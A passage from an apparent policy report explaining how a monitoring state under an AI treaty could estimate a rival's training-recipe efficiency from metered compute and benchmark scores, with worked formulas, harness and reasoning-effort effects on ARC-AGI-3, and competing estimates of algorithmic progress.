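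The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model retains. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two versions. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so earlier work stays usable.

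An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had even more varied results on the public games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it scored 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and its history condensed. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues got 95% from the same model with a harness that has it write out each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use the program to plan moves. They also gave the model more reasoning on a second run of the games that had gone badly, and kept the better score.

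Differences in test setup can overwhelm a capability estimate based on one test. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 3, those scores would imply capabilities 2.1 units apart, twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A score of 100% is even less useful because no finite capability corresponds to it. Fitting many benchmarks at once limits the error from any one of them, but not the error from a poor setup that lowers all of a model's scores.

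Published tables can mix test setups without making it obvious. ARC Prize's list of results gives 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the July score comes from the standard harness and the September one from the adapted harness. With the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a consistent way to compare models from different companies. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers get, because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. For an efficiency estimate, OpenAI's argument seems stronger, because an ability that training gave a model is still a product of the compute, even if it only appears when the model can remember its reasoning. But the best setup is hard to identify, and part of the 95% that Zeng and colleagues achieved is presumably due to the people who designed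 the harness. The monitoring state could test both models under several setups and see whether its conclusion changes.

### Computing spent on the answers

Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and users can choose how much. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
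| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score with the standard harness. It made little difference to the score with the adapted harness, perhaps because the model no longer had to work out the game again at every move. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as reasoning time grows.

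This computing takes place after training, so a meter on the training run doesn't record it. If the host's model reasons for ten times as long as the monitoring state's model and scores higher, the calculation will attribute the difference to the host's training recipe. Some of the difference may come from the recipe, since a model has to learn to use extra reasoning time well. To separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning, the monitoring state could give both models the same reasoning budget per question and repeat the comparison at several budgets. The Epoch index doesn't do this, because it uses each model's best result regardless of how much reasoning produced it.

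### Scores that overstate ability

A company can raise its scores by training specifically for well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by dividing recent benchmarks into nine for which leading AI companies publish results and ten for which they don't. If companies train for the tests they advertise, their models should look more capable on the first nine than on the other ten. The models did look more capable, by 0.12 units on average, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result isn't statistically significant.

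Even so, a bias of that size would matter for an efficiency estimate, because a real gain of 0.12 units would take about twice the training compute by the paper's central estimate of how capability rises with compute. The average could also hide one company that optimizes for benchmarks much more than others. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. A host whose companies release such models could therefore look more efficient than it is when the monitoring state compares those models with closed ones.

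Test questions can also leak into the training data, a problem called contamination. A model that has memorized an answer gets the point without having the ability. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that this is why the foundation reports top scores only on hidden sets of puzzles. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, though the hidden games may simply be harder. In other tests, GPT-6 Astra turned known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI acknowledges that such flaws may have been in the model's training data. A state with enough experts could write its own questions and keep them secret.

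Later fine-tuning raises a different problem, because it makes a real improvement that didn't come from the metered run. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in September 2026 and an updated version at 78.1% in October. If the monitoring state divides the October model's ability by the compute of the original run, it leaves out whatever compute went into the update. The omission is larger if the update was distilled from a stronger model. The cleanest comparison uses the earliest released version or adds the compute from later training.

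### What the monitoring state can get to test

With open weights, engineers have the model's parameters and can run it on their own computers. They can try any harness, set their own limits on reasoning, and keep their test questions private. The parameters stay the same, so they can repeat a test a year later. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether an ability was present but hard to bring out.

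Outsiders can ask their own questions through a paid interface, but the developer controls the settings. OpenAI's interface, for example, can retain a model's private reasoning between requests, but an outsider can't read it. The developer may also replace the model between two tests. Every question passes through the developer's computers, so using a secret test even once makes it less secret. A host government that wanted to obscure its companies' efficiency could ask them to restrict access from abroad, though it would be hard to keep out every foreign customer without hurting sales.

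A developer's self-reported scores are the weakest public evidence. Epoch AI warns that companies may select results that make a model look good, and it reduces this bias by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 Astra "somewhat selected". A company may also have chosen the setup and reasoning effort that gave the highest score, and outsiders may be unable to repeat the test.

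If a company keeps a model internal, the only available scores may be its own. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organization, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, so even a leaked score would be hard to use. Outsiders can test unreleased models if the developer agrees. Epoch AI and the evaluation organization METR, for example, tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, according to the same page.

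A host's best model may well be unreleased, so the best public score is a lower bound on what the host can do, as long as leaked questions or training for the test haven't inflated it. An unreleased model doesn't distort the efficiency estimate for a different training run whose model is public, but that estimate can miss a newer, more efficient recipe used for the unreleased model. The greater danger is matching a compute total to the wrong model. If the meter recorded the run for a strong internal model, and the monitoring state pairs that total with a weaker model released a few months later, the host will look much less efficient than it is.

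## Calculating the efficiency ratio

To turn a compute figure and a capability score into an efficiency ratio, the monitoring state needs to know how much capability extra compute usually adds. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) examined this relationship in 77 openly available language models from 21 families, each family being a set of models of different sizes that a developer built in much the same way. The paper reduced each model's benchmark results to a few summary scores, the first of which accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models. Within a family, that score rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the line explained more than 90% of the variation. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute.

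Ho and colleagues apply this pattern to their own capability scores:

C = k × ln F + b

- **C** is the model's capability score.
- **F** is its training compute in FLOP, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- **k** is the scaling slope. It gives the rise in the score each time compute grows by a factor of 2.72, with the training recipe fixed.
- **b** is the recipe term, the part of the score that compute doesn't explain. A better recipe has a higher b.

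Because the score rises with the logarithm of compute, multiplying compute by a given factor adds the same amount to the score for small and large models. With k = 0.168, Ho and colleagues' central estimate, doubling compute adds 0.12 units and a tenfold increase adds 0.39.

The monitoring state can't observe b, but it can rearrange the equation to get b = C − k × ln F. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the Solow residual in economics, which is the part of economic growth that increases in labor and capital don't explain. Economists often read the residual as technological progress, but it also contains whatever they failed to measure. Likewise, if a meter reads low or a test overstates the model's performance, b will be too high and the recipe will look better than it is.

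### From two recipe terms to one ratio

The efficiency ratio compares the compute that the monitoring state's own recipe would need to match the rival's model with the compute that the rival used. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Call the compute that the own recipe would need F*. It has to satisfy C_rival = k × ln F* + b_own, so ln F* = (C_rival − b_own) ÷ k.
2. The rival's actual compute satisfies the same equation with the rival's recipe term, so ln F_rival = (C_rival − b_rival) ÷ k.
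3. Subtracting one from the other removes C_rival and leaves ln(F* ÷ F_rival) = (b_rival − b_own) ÷ k.

Undoing the logarithm gives the formula:

efficiency ratio = F* ÷ F_rival = exp((b_rival − b_own) ÷ k)

A ratio of 3 means one's own recipe would need three times as much compute as the rival's to produce an equally capable model. A ratio below 1 means the rival's recipe is less efficient.

Suppose the monitoring state's model scores 2.3 after training on 10^26 FLOP, and the rival's scores 2.1 after 10^25. With k = 0.168:

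- The natural logarithm of 10^26 is 59.87, so b_own = 2.3 − 0.168 × 59.87 = −7.758.
- The natural logarithm of 10^25 is 57.56, so b_rival = 2.1 − 0.168 × 57.56 = −7.571.
- The difference is 0.187. Dividing by 0.168 gives 1.11, and exp(1.11) is about 3.0.

Each negative value is the score the line predicts for a model trained with a single operation, and only the difference between the values matters.

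The same calculation is easier to follow without the recipe terms:

efficiency ratio = (F_own ÷ F_rival) × exp((C_rival − C_own) ÷ k)

The rival's model reached 2.1, which is 0.2 units weaker than the observer's model. According to the slope, the observer's recipe could have reached 2.1 with about 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 3.3 times less compute than it used. The rival used 10^25 FLOP, so its recipe is about three times as efficient. The ratio is smaller than the tenfold difference in compute because part of that difference went into making the observer's model stronger.

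Ruan and colleagues do an equivalent calculation when they express a model's ability as the compute that a model from Llama 2, a family Meta released in 2023, would need to match it. They let each family have its own slope. To calculate F*, the monitoring state needs only the k and b of its own recipe, because F* is a point on that recipe's line. The rival's slope matters if the state wants to know whether the advantage would be the same for a larger or smaller model. Using a single k for both recipes assumes that it would, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes that assumption.

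### How researchers measured k

An analyst who estimates k from models with different recipes will usually get too high a value. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP that scores 1.6, and two years later trains another with 10^25 FLOP that scores 2.3. A line through the two points has a slope of 0.30. But if a better recipe contributed 0.3 points of the 0.7-point gain, compute contributed only 0.4, and the true slope is 0.17. Developers have increased compute and improved their recipes at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate in industry-wide data.

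Ho and colleagues avoid this by estimating k within families whose models share their algorithms and data. They had enough results for three families, all from Meta, with four models each. The slopes were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, and the average was 0.168. Allowing distilled models added Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with a slope of 0.15. They also fitted one line through every model with a known compute figure, regardless of recipe. As expected, this gave a steeper slope of 0.22, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.24.

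The choice makes a considerable difference to the example:

| Models used to measure k | k | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 2.6 |
| Average of the three LLaMA families | 0.168 | 3.0 |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 3.3 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 3.7 |
| All models together | 0.22 | 4.0 |

All of these slopes imply that the rival is more efficient. The advantage would disappear only if k were below about 0.087, which is lower than any measured value. So if the other inputs are right, the monitoring state can be fairly confident that the rival is more efficient, but it can't be sure whether the advantage is twofold or fourfold.

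Ho and colleagues distrust the slope of 0.12 because it's much lower than the other two LLaMA slopes and implies that algorithms have improved much faster than earlier studies found. As far as they know, Meta didn't distill the smaller LLaMA 3.1 models. Distillation could have explained the low slope, because it would have made the small models better than their own compute could make them, and so flattened the line from small to large. The team kept the LLaMA 3.1 family because it had no strong reason to drop it. Without that family, the average slope would be 0.19 and the ratio in the example would be 3.5.

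Four models are very few for estimating a slope. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) examines a similar task, using small models to estimate how well a larger one from the same family will predict text. It finds that these estimates are noisy and that a single outlier can cause a large error. LLaMA 2 seems to contain such an outlier. In a 2026 edition of its capabilities index, Epoch AI gives the 34-billion-parameter model a score of 104.6, slightly below the 13-billion-parameter model's 105.6. The 90% intervals for the four LLaMA 2 models are each 12 to 16 points wide, about the same as the 15-point gap between the smallest model's score and the largest's.

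The models are also old. Meta released all three families in 2023 and 2024, and the best of them scores 129 on the index, compared with more than 160 for the leading models in the summer of 2026. Developers have since added a lot of training that teaches models to reason before they answer. Nobody has shown that capability rises with compute at the same rate with this newer training, so the true k for a current model could lie outside the range of the LLaMA values.

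### Matched pairs

If the two models have the same capability score, the correction for unequal capability is exp(0) = 1 for any value of k, so the efficiency ratio is the own model's compute divided by the rival's. For example, if the host's model scored 2.1 using 10^25 FLOP and a company in the monitoring state had also reached 2.1, using 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the ratio would be 3, and the monitoring state would not need to measure a slope.

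A monitoring state should therefore look for the closest match among all the models its companies have trained, even if the closest match isn't their best model. The effect of an uncertain k grows quickly with the gap between the scores:

| Gap in capability score | Largest ratio divided by smallest, for k from 0.12 to 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 3.8 |

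Even models that seem evenly matched may need a correction for capability. Ho and colleagues mention that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and that GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. That would make OpenAI's recipe about five times as efficient if the two models were equally capable. The paper's own capability scores, however, are 2.65 for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and 2.51 for Grok 4. Correcting for that gap with k = 0.168 raises the ratio to more than 11, and the three LLaMA slopes give values from 10 to 16. The low slope gives the highest ratio here because the more efficient model is also the more capable one, whereas it gave the lowest ratio in the earlier example, where the rival's model was weaker.

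Loose matching probably also explains some of the scatter in estimates of algorithmic progress. As a check on their main method, Ho and colleagues grouped models into bands of similar capability and measured how quickly the compute needed to reach each band fell. The annual reduction ranged from twofold to 400-fold across bands. Each band was 0.3 units wide, and with k = 0.168 a model at the top of a band would need six times the compute of one at the bottom.

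*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same approach with a different capability index. It tracks the least compute that had been enough to reach each level of capability. The estimates range from a twofold reduction a year at one level to about 30,000-fold at another. A commenter objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result because their developers had used unusually large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient recipes. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The commenter then withdrew the claim, but still thought this was a big change from dropping two data points. A monitoring state with only one matched pair would be even more vulnerable to an unusual model. If its own company had wasted compute on the model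 used for comparison, a rival with normal efficiency would look unusually efficient.

### Which input limits the estimate

An error in measured compute makes the ratio wrong by the same factor, whatever the value of k. If the meter overstates the rival's compute by 25%, the ratio is too low by a factor of 1.25.

Errors in the capability score matter more than errors in measured compute because the formula divides them by k, a small number, and then takes the exponential. With k = 0.168, an error of 0.1 units changes the ratio by a factor of exp(0.1 ÷ 0.168), or about 1.8. Measured compute would have to be wrong by about 80% to change the ratio as much. The same 0.1-unit error changes the ratio by a factor of 2.3 if k = 0.12 and 1.6 if k = 0.20.

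An error of 0.1 units is ordinary. It equals about 2.4 points on the Epoch index, and Epoch AI's 90% intervals for leading models from 2026 typically extend 2 to 3 points either side of the estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has an estimate of 161.1 and an interval of 158.7 to 164.4.

The monitoring state also has to compare two uncertain scores. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 157.3 on the index, and Claude Opus 4.8, from the American company Anthropic, scores 157.7. These scores are close, but if their errors are independent, the true gap could differ from the estimated one by about 3 points in either direction, and each point corresponds to about 28% more or less compute. Suppose a treaty revealed that Kimi K3 had taken half as much training compute as Claude Opus 4.8. The best estimate of the efficiency ratio would be 1.8, but the uncertainty in the scores alone would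 put the ratio anywhere from 0.8 to 4, so the monitoring state couldn't rule out that the two recipes were equally efficient. Although k has no effect on the estimate from a matched pair, it still determines how much compute an error in the scores corresponds to.

The main errors compare as follows, with k = 0.168 except in the last row:

| Source of error | Size of error | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
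| Compute, estimated from power | 15%, the median error of the three-signal version in the two-chip test | Factor of 1.15 |
| Compute, with a less accurate meter | 25% | Factor of 1.25 |
| Compute, with utilization guessed | Anywhere from 25% to 50% utilization | Factor of 1.4 either way |
| Capability of one model | 0.1 units | Factor of 1.8 |
| Gap between two models | 0.15 units, if each score is uncertain by 2.5 points | Factor of 2.4 |
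| Scaling slope | 0.12 to 0.20, with a capability gap of 0.2 | From 1.9 to 3.7 |

Once the monitoring state has a reasonable compute figure, error in the capability score is therefore the main limit on the estimate's precision. In the worked example, if the errors are independent, a 25% error in compute and a 2.5-point error in each score combine to an uncertainty of a factor of about 2.5 in either direction, so the ratio of 3.0 could be anything from 1.2 to 7.6. A perfect compute meter would reduce that factor only to 2.4, and guessing the utilization would raise it only to 2.6. Telemetry is very useful if the state would otherwise have no compute figure, but making it more precise improves the estimate very little.

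Better testing would help more. *A benchmark is a sensor*, another LessWrong post, uses a toy model to estimate how precisely a single benchmark result identifies a model's position on the Epoch index. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 identifies it to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% leaves an uncertainty of 4 points because the benchmark is nearly saturated. These uncertainties are equivalent to factors of about 1.2 and 2.7 in compute. The post warns against taking the exact curves seriously, but the monitoring state would still learn more from tests on which both models score near 50% than from tests that are nearly saturated.

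*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, November 2026) introduced a new method for calculating the Epoch index that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Direct comparisons are useful here because two models tested on the same benchmarks share any error in the estimated difficulty of those benchmarks. Much of that error should cancel when an analyst subtracts one score from the other, so treating the scores as independent may overstate the uncertainty. However, the uncertainty estimates don't account for errors caused by a poor test setup or by a company training for the benchmarks, and those errors could be larger than the ones they do account for.

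### Several runs by the same host

A treaty that runs for years would give the monitoring state many compute figures from the same host, and it can infer more from these than from a single pair.

Averaging several comparisons reduces random error. If four comparisons are each uncertain by a factor of 2.5 in either direction and their errors are independent, their average is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6. The comparisons have to use different models on both sides, because an error in the score of a shared baseline model would affect all four in the same way. The average is also less informative if the host changed its training recipe between runs.

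If the host trains models of different sizes with the same recipe, the monitoring state can estimate the host's own k. Suppose the host also releases a smaller model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and scores 1.7. The larger one scored 2.1 with ten times the compute, so the slope is 0.4 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.17. This estimate is fragile because an error of 0.1 in either score would move it to 0.13 or 0.22, almost the full range of published values. With a hundredfold difference in compute, the same error would shift the slope half as much. The monitoring state also needs to know that the models share a recipe. Companies often distill their small models from larger ones, which would make the slope look too low.

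The host's slope would show how its lead might change with scale. If its k is higher than the monitoring state's, the same increase in compute raises its capability more, and its lead grows as both sides train larger models.

When the host does change its recipe, the monitoring state can calculate b for each new model and track the change. A rise of 0.1 in a year would mean that the host could match its old results with 1.8 times less compute. This trend is less sensitive to some errors than any single ratio. If the meter always reads 20% low, or the tests always favor the host's models by the same amount, every value of b is wrong by the same amount and the yearly change is still right. A bias that changes over time would distort the trend, for example if a company began to train much harder for well-known benchmarks.

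A sudden jump in b could indicate that the host has found something important, but the monitoring state would need to guard against false alarms. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a related method, which detects when the best models begin to improve at least twice as fast. It usually detected a real acceleration within two or three months under moderate noise. But it also reported accelerations in 38% of simulations that contained none, and in 54% under some conditions. Those simulations included dozens of new models a year. A monitoring state that saw only a few large runs from one host would have much less data.

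### What a state with its own laboratories can add

Public analysts can apply the same formula, but they lack compute figures for many of the models they most want to compare. Ruan and colleagues could fit the relationship between compute and capability only for models whose developers had published enough information, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The LessWrong post on algorithmic progress relies on models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate with reasonable confidence, which leaves out several leading closed models and, as the post acknowledges, may make inefficient models such as Grok 3 look like the best of their time. The monitoring state would have metered compute figures for the host's models and, if its own companies cooperate, exact figures for their models.

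A cooperating company could also supply k. Before an expensive run, developers often train a series of smaller models with the same recipe to predict how the large one will turn out. Such a series can contain more models than the four in each LLaMA family. F* depends only on the slope of the company's own recipe, so the monitoring state could use the slope from this series instead of values measured on Meta's models from 2023 and 2024. It would still have to run the same tests on the company's models as on the rival's, because a slope measured on one capability scale doesn't carry over to another.

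The company could create a matched pair by training a new model with its own recipe and the same compute as the rival's model. In the worked example, the rival's model scored 2.1 with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the compute the company used for its original model. If k is 0.168, the company's new model should score about 1.91 with 10^25 FLOP. The difference of 0.19 would be the extra capability the rival gets from the same compute, measured without using a slope.

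To turn that difference into an efficiency ratio, the company could train a second model on 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If this model also scores 2.1, the ratio is 3. If it scores a little more or less, the remaining gap is small enough that the exact value of k hardly matters. With enough access to the rival's model, the company could also test it and the new models under the same conditions. An analyst working from published scores can't run that test on a baseline model that was never trained.

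The two runs would use 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40% of the compute for the original model. That's a lot of compute for one estimate, and errors in the test scores would still affect it. The monitoring state could use less by waiting for the host to release a small model and matching that one instead. For a host model trained on 10^24 FLOP, the equivalent pair of runs would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP. But if the treaty monitors both parties, the runs may show up in the compute records that the monitoring state has to share, and the host could work out what they were for.

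## How the ratio depends on scale, comparison model and date

The formula for the efficiency ratio assumes that one recipe is better than another by the same factor at every scale. If the host's recipe is three times as efficient in a run of 10^24 FLOP, the formula implies that it will also be three times as efficient at 10^26. Ho and colleagues made this assumption because they had too little data on models of very different sizes to test it. Experiments on small models suggest that the assumption is roughly right for many improvements but badly wrong for a few.

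### Gains that grow with training compute

Researchers often describe a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the old method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues treat this gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. They mainly compare the Transformer with the architecture it replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time.

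The team trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. No model can reach zero loss, because text is never fully predictable, so the team subtracted 1.9 as an estimate of the unavoidable part. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

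The gain grows because extra compute helps the Transformer more. For each architecture, the results fit a curve of this form, where F is training compute and A and α are constants:

loss − 1.9 = A × F^(−α)

The team measured an α of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute shows that the Transformer's advantage grows as its compute raised to the power (0.093 ÷ 0.067) − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

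By contrast, the gains from most later improvements depended little on model size. The team built a "Retro Transformer" by undoing four changes that developers made after 2017, such as a better way of encoding word order. Its α was 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, so the four changes helped the larger models about as much as the smaller ones. The gain from switching to a newer optimizer also hardly varied with size.

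The gains also did not multiply. Multiplying the gains from the four changes tested separately gives 3.55, but together the changes gave a gain of only 1.33. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The team suspects that the parts of a modern model are adapted to each other, so removing one loses more efficiency than adding it originally gained. If a monitoring state knew which published techniques the host used and multiplied their reported gains, it would therefore probably get too high a ratio.

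The paper describes one other improvement whose benefit depends strongly on scale, a change in the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. A 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues put most of any extra compute into a larger model, while the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule increases model size and data equally. According to the team's formula, which assumes the Chinchilla results are correct, switching to the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. Two companies with the same architecture and equally good data could therefore appear almost equally efficient in small runs but far apart in large ones, only because one followed the older rule.

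### How far the experiments reach

The models in these experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight V100 chips. The team extrapolates from these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for a notable 2023 model and more than ten thousand times the compute of any of the experiments. At that scale, the switch to the Transformer would contribute a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and everything else together 2.6, for a total of about 3,360.

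Small errors in α make a large difference over that distance. If the gap between the two values of α were up to 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the experiments at 10^16 FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* takes the finding seriously but notes that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale.

Some independent evidence supports a large gain from the Transformer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses translation results from the paper that introduced the Transformer to estimate a gain of 20 to 50. The MIT team's extrapolation to 2017 compute levels gives a somewhat higher gain of 77.

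The evidence is thinner for newer methods. Many current models use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some of the parameters for each token. The MIT team assumed that this design gives a gain of a factor of 2 at any scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later papers in which the gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ widely. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at only 10^20 FLOP. Forethought also expects that training models to reason works better at larger scale, but knows of no conclusive measurements.

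Some advantages may instead shrink as scale increases. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering out low-quality text helps in small training runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models because they have enough capacity to absorb poor text.

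### The host's next run

Suppose the monitoring state has measured a ratio of 3 for a host model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and the host is about to start a run of 10^26. If the host's advantage comes from improvements that work equally well at any scale, the ratio will still be 3. If the advantage grows with scale as quickly as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, the ratio will be about 7. If the advantage comes mainly from filtering data, the ratio may fall toward 1.

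A constant ratio seems a reasonable first guess when both countries train similar Transformers and the next run is only a few times larger, because the modern and retro versions improved with compute at nearly the same rate. The guess is much weaker if one side has changed its basic architecture or if the next run is a hundred times larger. Comparing several of the host's models of different sizes would check whether the ratio is constant, if those models share a recipe.

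A company can save compute in the matched-pair test by matching one of the host's small models, but dependence on scale also makes this version less reliable. Sanderson and colleagues found that some techniques designed for large models made their smaller test models worse, and that this loss shrank to zero as the models grew. If the host's advantage came from techniques like these, a test at 10^24 FLOP could find no advantage, or even a disadvantage, while the host's largest model was well ahead.

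### Which model to compare with

The choice of baseline can change the estimated efficiency gain even when the host's recipe stays the same. The MIT team gives the example of a developer that trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute each year and changes nothing else. Its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but stays flat when measured against an ordinary Transformer, over which the team assumes a constant twofold advantage. A monitoring state that kept using an old domestic model as its baseline could therefore infer rapid efficiency gains at a host that was only buying more chips.

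Companies working at the same time also differ widely in efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs between developers by a factor of up to 61. Progress shared by all developers over the period it studied reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.5. Efficiency also varied considerably between models from the same developer.

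This problem is central to the dispute over Scher's post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. Scher, who also led the work on the draft treaty, used models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell an average of 57-fold per year.

For each capability level, the post starts from the first model to reach it, however much compute that model used. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors, objected in a comment that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were wasteful starting points. Scher's list of limitations includes a similar case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one of the capability levels about a week after Grok 3 with much less estimated compute, though training methods had not improved tenfold in that week. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, the fivefold drop in compute from Grok 4 to GPT-5, a month later, would imply a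 240-million-fold improvement per year if the trend continued.

Scher reran the analysis without the two models and also pointed to three capability levels that include neither of them, which still showed falls of 17-fold, 26-fold and 17-fold a year. Shah withdrew the objection and agreed that threefold a year is too low for this kind of catching up. But Shah still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because companies increasingly train for benchmarks and newer models use more compute to produce their answers.

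Scher's and Shah's forecasts ended up close together. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough to reach about the same score a year later, a 20-fold reduction. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction.

Scher's reply is convincing for an average over many capability levels, but a monitoring state may have only one comparison. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, credit DeepSeek-V3 with an elevenfold gain based on a comparison with Llama 3.1-405B.

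Shah suggested reporting separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. The monitoring state could likewise calculate a ratio for each of its own companies. If the host's recipe is three times as efficient as company A's, and company B's is five times as efficient as company A's, the host's ratio against company B is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. The host is then ahead of company A but behind company B, the monitoring state's best.

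### From a ratio to months

An efficiency ratio is easier to interpret as a length of time. If the monitoring state's companies keep improving at their usual pace, the time they need to become as efficient as the host is now is:

months = 12 × ln(efficiency ratio) ÷ ln(annual rate)

The annual rate is the factor by which better recipes cut the compute needed for a fixed capability each year. With a ratio of 3 and a rate of 6, the formula gives 12 × 1.10 ÷ 1.79, or about 7 months.

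The older estimate of about threefold a year, which the draft treaty cites, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. It means a halving about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure more exactly as 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. That interval alone means a threefold advantage could represent 7 to 23 months of progress.

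*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the old estimate mostly reflects the one-time switch to the Transformer. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 because models got larger. The method behind the estimate would count this as a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even if the algorithms had stayed the same.

In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of 6, with a range from 1 to 50, by following the most capable models. When they followed the most efficient models, those with the highest recipe terms, the rate was 9, with a range from 3 to 40. Most of the uncertainty comes from the scaling slope k. In the 2026 Epoch AI article, which calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", Ho raised the best guess to about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, to allow for improvements in post-training.

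Other recent publications give different numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. Patel and Han measured only 1.57 by training models with publicly documented recipes from 2019 to 2025 on datasets from the same years. Their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, and they think larger runs might show bigger gains.

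| Annual rate | Basis | Time equivalent of a threefold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, small runs with public recipes and data | 29 months |
| 3 | Older estimate for 2012–2023 | 12 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 7 months |
| 9 | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 6 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI, 2026 best guess | 6 months |
| 20 | Scher's overall guess for catching up | 4 months |

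The rate should match the baseline. If the monitoring state compares the host with its own most efficient company, the figure for the most efficient models is the natural choice. The catch-up figure of 20 would make the host's lead look too short, because it includes the easy gains available from an inefficient starting model. Cooperating companies could provide a record of how quickly their own recipes have improved, which would be better than any of these figures.

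### Dates and compute limits

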